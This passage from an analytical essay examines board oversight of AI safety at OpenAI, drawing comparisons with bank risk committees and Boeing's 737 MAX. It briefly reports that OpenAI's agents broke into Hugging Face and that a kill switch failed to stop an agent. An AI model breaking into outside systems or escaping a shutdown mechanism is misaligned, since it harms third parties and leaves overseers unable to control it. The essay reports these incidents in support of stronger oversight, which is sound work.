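They could also propose that the Foundation's board replace the Group directors who opposed dismissing the chief executive. The new Group board would then vote on the dismissal. The Foundation's bylaws determine whether one or two directors can force it to vote on such a proposal.

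This route is more limited than it appears because the two boards share so many members. Suppose the Group board consists of the nine people who sit on both boards, each votes the same way on both, and a simple majority decides.

| Directors on both boards who favour dismissal | Vote on the Group board | Vote on the Foundation board, with Kolter and Christiano in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | Fails, 3 to 6 | Fails, 5 to 6 |
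| 4 of 9 | Fails, 4 to 5 | Passes, 6 to 5 |
| 5 of 9 | Passes, 5 to 4 | Not needed |

The two safety directors' votes would therefore change the result only if exactly four of the other nine agreed with them. Even then, a six-to-five vote to replace colleagues would give them weak support in a dispute with the chief executive. And if Not For Private Gain is right that the Foundation shares its power to remove Group directors, someone else might be able to remove the replacements.

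The other nine directors could presumably also vote the safety directors off the Foundation's board or the SSC. California's right to advance notice does not obviously cover replacing a member.

Dismissing Altman would probably be at least as difficult in practice as it was in 2023. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News, so employees and shareholders may have more to lose. The SSC's power to halt a release is a better tool for most disputes. A halt takes three votes instead of six, a court can enforce it, and employees keep their jobs and their chief executive. It would still cost the company money, especially before a stock market listing, but the committee can lift it once managers fix the problem.

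Halting releases cannot solve the problem OpenAI's old board described, which was that it didn't trust the chief executive's reports, because a committee in that position cannot know which releases to stop. The directors should first make sure that written safety decisions reach them directly. They could also hire a law firm to investigate while the chief executive stays in the job. In 2023, OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, first and hired investigators three weeks later.

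If the investigation supports dismissal, the directors need a successor who knows the reasons and has agreed to defend them. They also need at least one documented example they can publish without exposing a source. They should work out what will happen to employees' shares, and call the largest investors shortly before the announcement so that none learns of it from the news.

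## Judging whether board oversight works

A safety director can read the right reports and ask good questions without making the company any safer. Nobody can measure the effect directly, because there are too few frontier AI developers and they have had safety directors for too short a time. Banks are the best substitute because the US has thousands of them, regulators have long wanted experts on their boards, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis exposed the ones that had taken dangerous risks.

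### Financial experts on bank boards

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. These banks did slightly better than others in those years and much worse once the crisis began. This pattern does not fit the explanation given by many reformers after the crisis, who blamed bank directors who did not understand finance.

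An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010), reports a similar result for US banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. The sample runs from 2003 to 2008 and includes up to 322 firms in a year. Independent directors counted as financial experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or economics, or invested professionally. These experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the firms had none.

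The researchers compared firms with more and fewer experts, allowing for differences such as size and whether the firm had a chief risk officer. Large banks accounted for most of the pattern. Those with more experts held less capital to absorb losses, but they had not made more property loans.

In a later post under the same title, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) suggested two reasons why experts might favour risk. One is that they understand what shareholders stand to gain. Suppose shareholders have put $10 million into a bank that also holds $90 million of deposits. A gamble with an even chance of gaining $12 million or losing $20 million loses $4 million on average. But shareholders can lose only their $10 million, so they gain $1 million on average. If the gamble fails, depositors or the government bear the other $10 million of the loss. A director who understands this and owes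 a duty to shareholders may support the gamble.

Boards with more financial expertise may also take more risk because people who have worked with complex investments may be more comfortable with them. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found that German cooperative banks with more expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. They suspected overconfidence was the cause. In Britain, Apergis (2019), in *Financial Experts on the Board*, linked experts to both higher risk and better performance.

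These studies do not prove that experts cause risk-taking, because a bank that wants to take risks may appoint directors who understand them. Minton and colleagues found no evidence that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp a risky strategy, but they could not rule out every such explanation. The same banks might also have done even worse without their experts.

Banks are also only loosely comparable to AI developers. Banks usually want financial experts who know how to make money, while an AI developer appoints a safety director who knows how things go wrong. The bank studies therefore don't show that Paul Christiano will make OpenAI more reckless. Still, both mechanisms could affect a safety director. Someone who has worked with dangerous models for years may find them less alarming than a newcomer would, and a director with shares in the company would profit from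 a successful gamble.

The kind of expertise probably matters more than the amount. *Banking on the Lawyers* (2023), a study of lawyers on bank boards, argues that directors need both independence and the skill to think critically about risk. It describes lawyers as good at assessing the risks of lawsuits and regulation.

### Banks with powerful risk managers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked mainly at how banks organised their risk management. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six measures into an index:

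- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical method called principal component analysis set the weights, so the researchers did not have to decide which measure was most important.

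They compared the index with each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across banks. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. For an average bank, that would reduce tail risk from 4.7% to between about 4.4% and 4.1%. The improvement is modest but useful, given how little it costs to reorganise a risk department.

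Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it, and their tail risk was about 11% lower. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of the crisis effects, because a risk-averse bank may choose both safer loans and stronger controls. The 13.2% estimate is less exposed to this problem because it compares each bank with itself over time. A bank could still have become more risk-averse and changed both its loans and its controls as a result, but further tests suggested that this was not the whole explanation.

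The index cannot show which of the six measures did the most good, but its data suggest that a job title does not guarantee standing within a bank. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, but in 2009 that officer was among the five highest-paid executives at only 43.5% of them.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks whose boards had more independent directors with finance experience tended to score lower on an index of the strength of internal risk controls. They think the banks treated experienced directors as a substitute for strong controls. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it appointed a famous safety director and then neglected its testing team.

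Banks also did not reliably learn from their losses. Those with the worst tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls than other banks over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster.

All of these studies measure financial outcomes rather than accidents, and most describe boards by their directors' qualifications. *Boards of Directors and Financial Risk during the Credit Crisis* argues that this leaves much of what boards do unexplained. To explain it, a researcher would have to see what directors were told and what they asked, which is normally confidential. A lawsuit against Boeing's directors made much of this information public for that company.

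### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Shareholders then sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. Zurn (2021), the Delaware judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, set out the facts as the shareholders alleged them, drawing partly on Boeing's internal documents.

Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. Airbus was winning customers with a more fuel-efficient aircraft, and Boeing planned to compete by putting larger engines on an existing design. The directors asked about engine options, staffing, schedules and contracts. According to three people present, nobody asked how the engines would affect safety. The board then gave the chief executive full authority over the final design, without requiring further board approval.

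The new engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that lightning, ice or a bird could disrupt. In 2013, engineers proposed a way to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing's analysts later concluded that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but they assumed pilots would react within four.

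None of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of its development until the fleet was grounded in 2019. Boeing's Safety Review Board was an internal group, like OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, and had no way of reporting to the directors. In summer 2018 a manager at the 737 factory warned a superior that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but the directors never heard about the warning.

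Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the October crash a week after it happened. He told the directors that the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. The US aviation regulator soon estimated that without a software change, the fleet would have a fatal crash every two or three years.

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let Boeing shareholders proceed with claims that the directors had breached both parts of their oversight duty, by having no system to monitor aircraft safety and by ignoring red flags. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

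If they were, the trouble was that the directors had no way to learn about a sensor, a software change and a worried factory manager. Lack of knowledge about Boeing's products was not the problem, since they had approved the 737 MAX themselves and followed its production closely. A rule that managers must tell the board about every new aircraft would not have helped.

It is less clear whether an expert director would have caught the problem with MCAS. The shareholders described many of the directors as political insiders or executives with financial expertise. An aviation engineer on the board might have asked about the larger engines in 2011, but Boeing had not yet designed MCAS. The engineer would have had to keep asking as the design changed, and the board had given up its right to approve those changes.

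Boeing's directors set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died, but investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

Boeing's safety committee did not prevent a serious and basic manufacturing failure more than four years after it began work. This doesn't prove the committee was useless, because nobody knows how many other defects Boeing caught with its encouragement, and directors don't check for missing bolts themselves. But it is a good reason to doubt any company that offers a new safety committee as proof that it has solved its problems.

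### What AI companies' frameworks promise

Lawsuits have revealed too little about how AI developers' boards oversee safety, so outsiders mostly have to judge published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Companies could score up to 100% on each criterion and received lower marks for vague promises such as "may consider". One researcher scored each section first, and others reviewed the results.

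| What the researchers scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 34% | 33% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| Board committee overseeing risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest overall scores, but even these were low against the researchers' demanding standard, which was based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the researchers, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, had helped write the proposals that the criteria came from, so a low score partly means that a company does not organise itself as they recommend. Even so, higher scores were possible, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance.

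Stelling and colleagues report board-level risk committee oversight at only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean company Naver. That count is generous, because Anthropic's framework had the board approve it and receive reports but did not mention a risk committee. Anthropic has since disclosed that it has one. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI has since been rewriting its own framework. The scores are therefore best read as a record of what the companies promised in 2025.

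They also grade what companies promise rather than what they do, so a company could score well even if its safety committee never used its powers. OpenAI got its 90% because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) demand reports from management and lets the board reverse management's decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while that framework was in force, and the public still doesn't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

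Google DeepMind scored only 12% on governance, but its directors may do more than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they promise. As an example of doing less, they point out that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

Rankings also change with the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers safety practices outside the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

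### The case against relying on boards

Some critics think better committees would not solve the underlying problem. In May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure to make a profit, and that governments need to regulate them. Their main evidence was their own experience on OpenAI's board, which used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, only for him to return within days.

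Bret Taylor and Larry Summers mostly defended Altman's openness and OpenAI's record in their reply. That is relevant to whether the old board treated him fairly, but it is a weak answer to the argument about profit, because even a perfectly honest chief executive would have investors to satisfy and competitors to beat.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, made a related criticism when he left in October 2026 after more than three years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company deals with safety problems only once they emerge, citing among other examples the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in backups so that one failure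 does not become a disaster.

Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that OpenAI moved too fast for that to be realistic. This is discouraging for a part-time director, who sees much less of the company than he did. But the SSC's members can vote to halt a release, which Robinson could not do.

Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from what happens. The practice has a reasonable defence, since nobody can predict every way people will misuse a model, and a limited release can reveal problems while they are still small. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the company can correct it the next week. But after an irreversible loss of control, the danger that most worries Robinson, there may be no chance to apply the lesson.

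OpenAI paused training, built faster monitoring and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the months after the Hugging Face attack, but most of this fits Robinson's description of a company that reacts to failures. The two delays that Zico Kolter's committee requested are better evidence against that description, because as far as anyone knows they did not follow an accident.

The aviation example also supports Toner and McCauley's view more than it supports relying on boards. Airlines and manufacturers answer to regulators and independent accident investigators, and the Boeing shareholders alleged that the US regulator had often let the company regulate itself. Critics of AI self-governance are probably right that a board will not resist strong commercial pressure for long without outside support. But the SSC already has some, because California can ask a court to enforce the SSC's power to halt a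 release. Governments also need someone inside a company who will receive a warning and has the authority to act on it.

### Signs an outsider can check

Investors, journalists and officials can look for five signs that a board's safety committee is doing its job.

| Sign | What to look for | What is public about OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|
| A published charter | The risks the committee covers and its exact powers | An agreement with California gives it power to halt releases, but OpenAI has not published the contract that puts this into effect |
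| Meetings | How often the committee meets and who attends | No known figures |
| Delays | Which releases it delayed, for how long and why | Two formal requests, for models nobody has named |
| Access to staff | Private meetings with testers, and the committee's own staff | A 2024 promise of regular contact with safety teams, but no known staff of its own |
| Outside audits | Who checks the company's conduct, and whether the committee sees the full findings | OpenAI has announced embedded assessors, but not what the committee will receive from them |

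A charter is easy to write, so having one proves little, but an omission can be revealing. According to the shareholders, none of Boeing's committee charters mentioned aircraft safety, and anyone who read them before the crashes could have asked why. Minutes would be more informative, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit. Directors still have a good reason to keep them. The law firm Weil (2021) pointed out that the judge in the Boeing case thought it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was missing from the company's documents.

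As a rough benchmark, the bank risk committees in Ellul and Yerramilli's study met about five times a year on average, and the most active quarter of them met at least eight times. A frontier AI developer's committee probably needs to meet at least eight times a year, since OpenAI released Astra four weeks after its first warning about the model's cyber capabilities. Listed companies often publish how many times their committees met, so Anthropic may do so. OpenAI's figures could stay private even after a stock market listing, because the SSC belongs to the Foundation, not the business that would be listed.

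Delays are harder to interpret. Suppose a committee reviews 16 major releases over two years and delays none of them. If each had an independent 20% chance of needing a delay, the chance that none did would be

0.8^16 ≈ 3%

A perfect record would then suggest that the committee was approving everything. But if only 5% of releases needed a delay, the chance of a perfect record would be 44%, and an outsider could learn very little from it. Managers may also fix problems early because they expect the committee to object. Publishing the conditions that the committee attached to releases, as well as the delays, would therefore help.

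To judge whether staff can reach the committee, outsiders can ask former employees whether they ever met one of its members and what happened when they raised a concern. Asking several is worthwhile because former employees may have grievances. The SSC could show that staff can reach it by confirming that it has read the file on the three researchers who wrote to it after their dismissal, without revealing the file's contents.

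Outside audits are potentially the best of the five signs because they can test what a company does. For example, after Robinson's account of a failed kill switch, an auditor could check OpenAI's claim of a 35-second halt by triggering one without warning and publishing how long it took. The company would have to agree in advance not to block the result. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.
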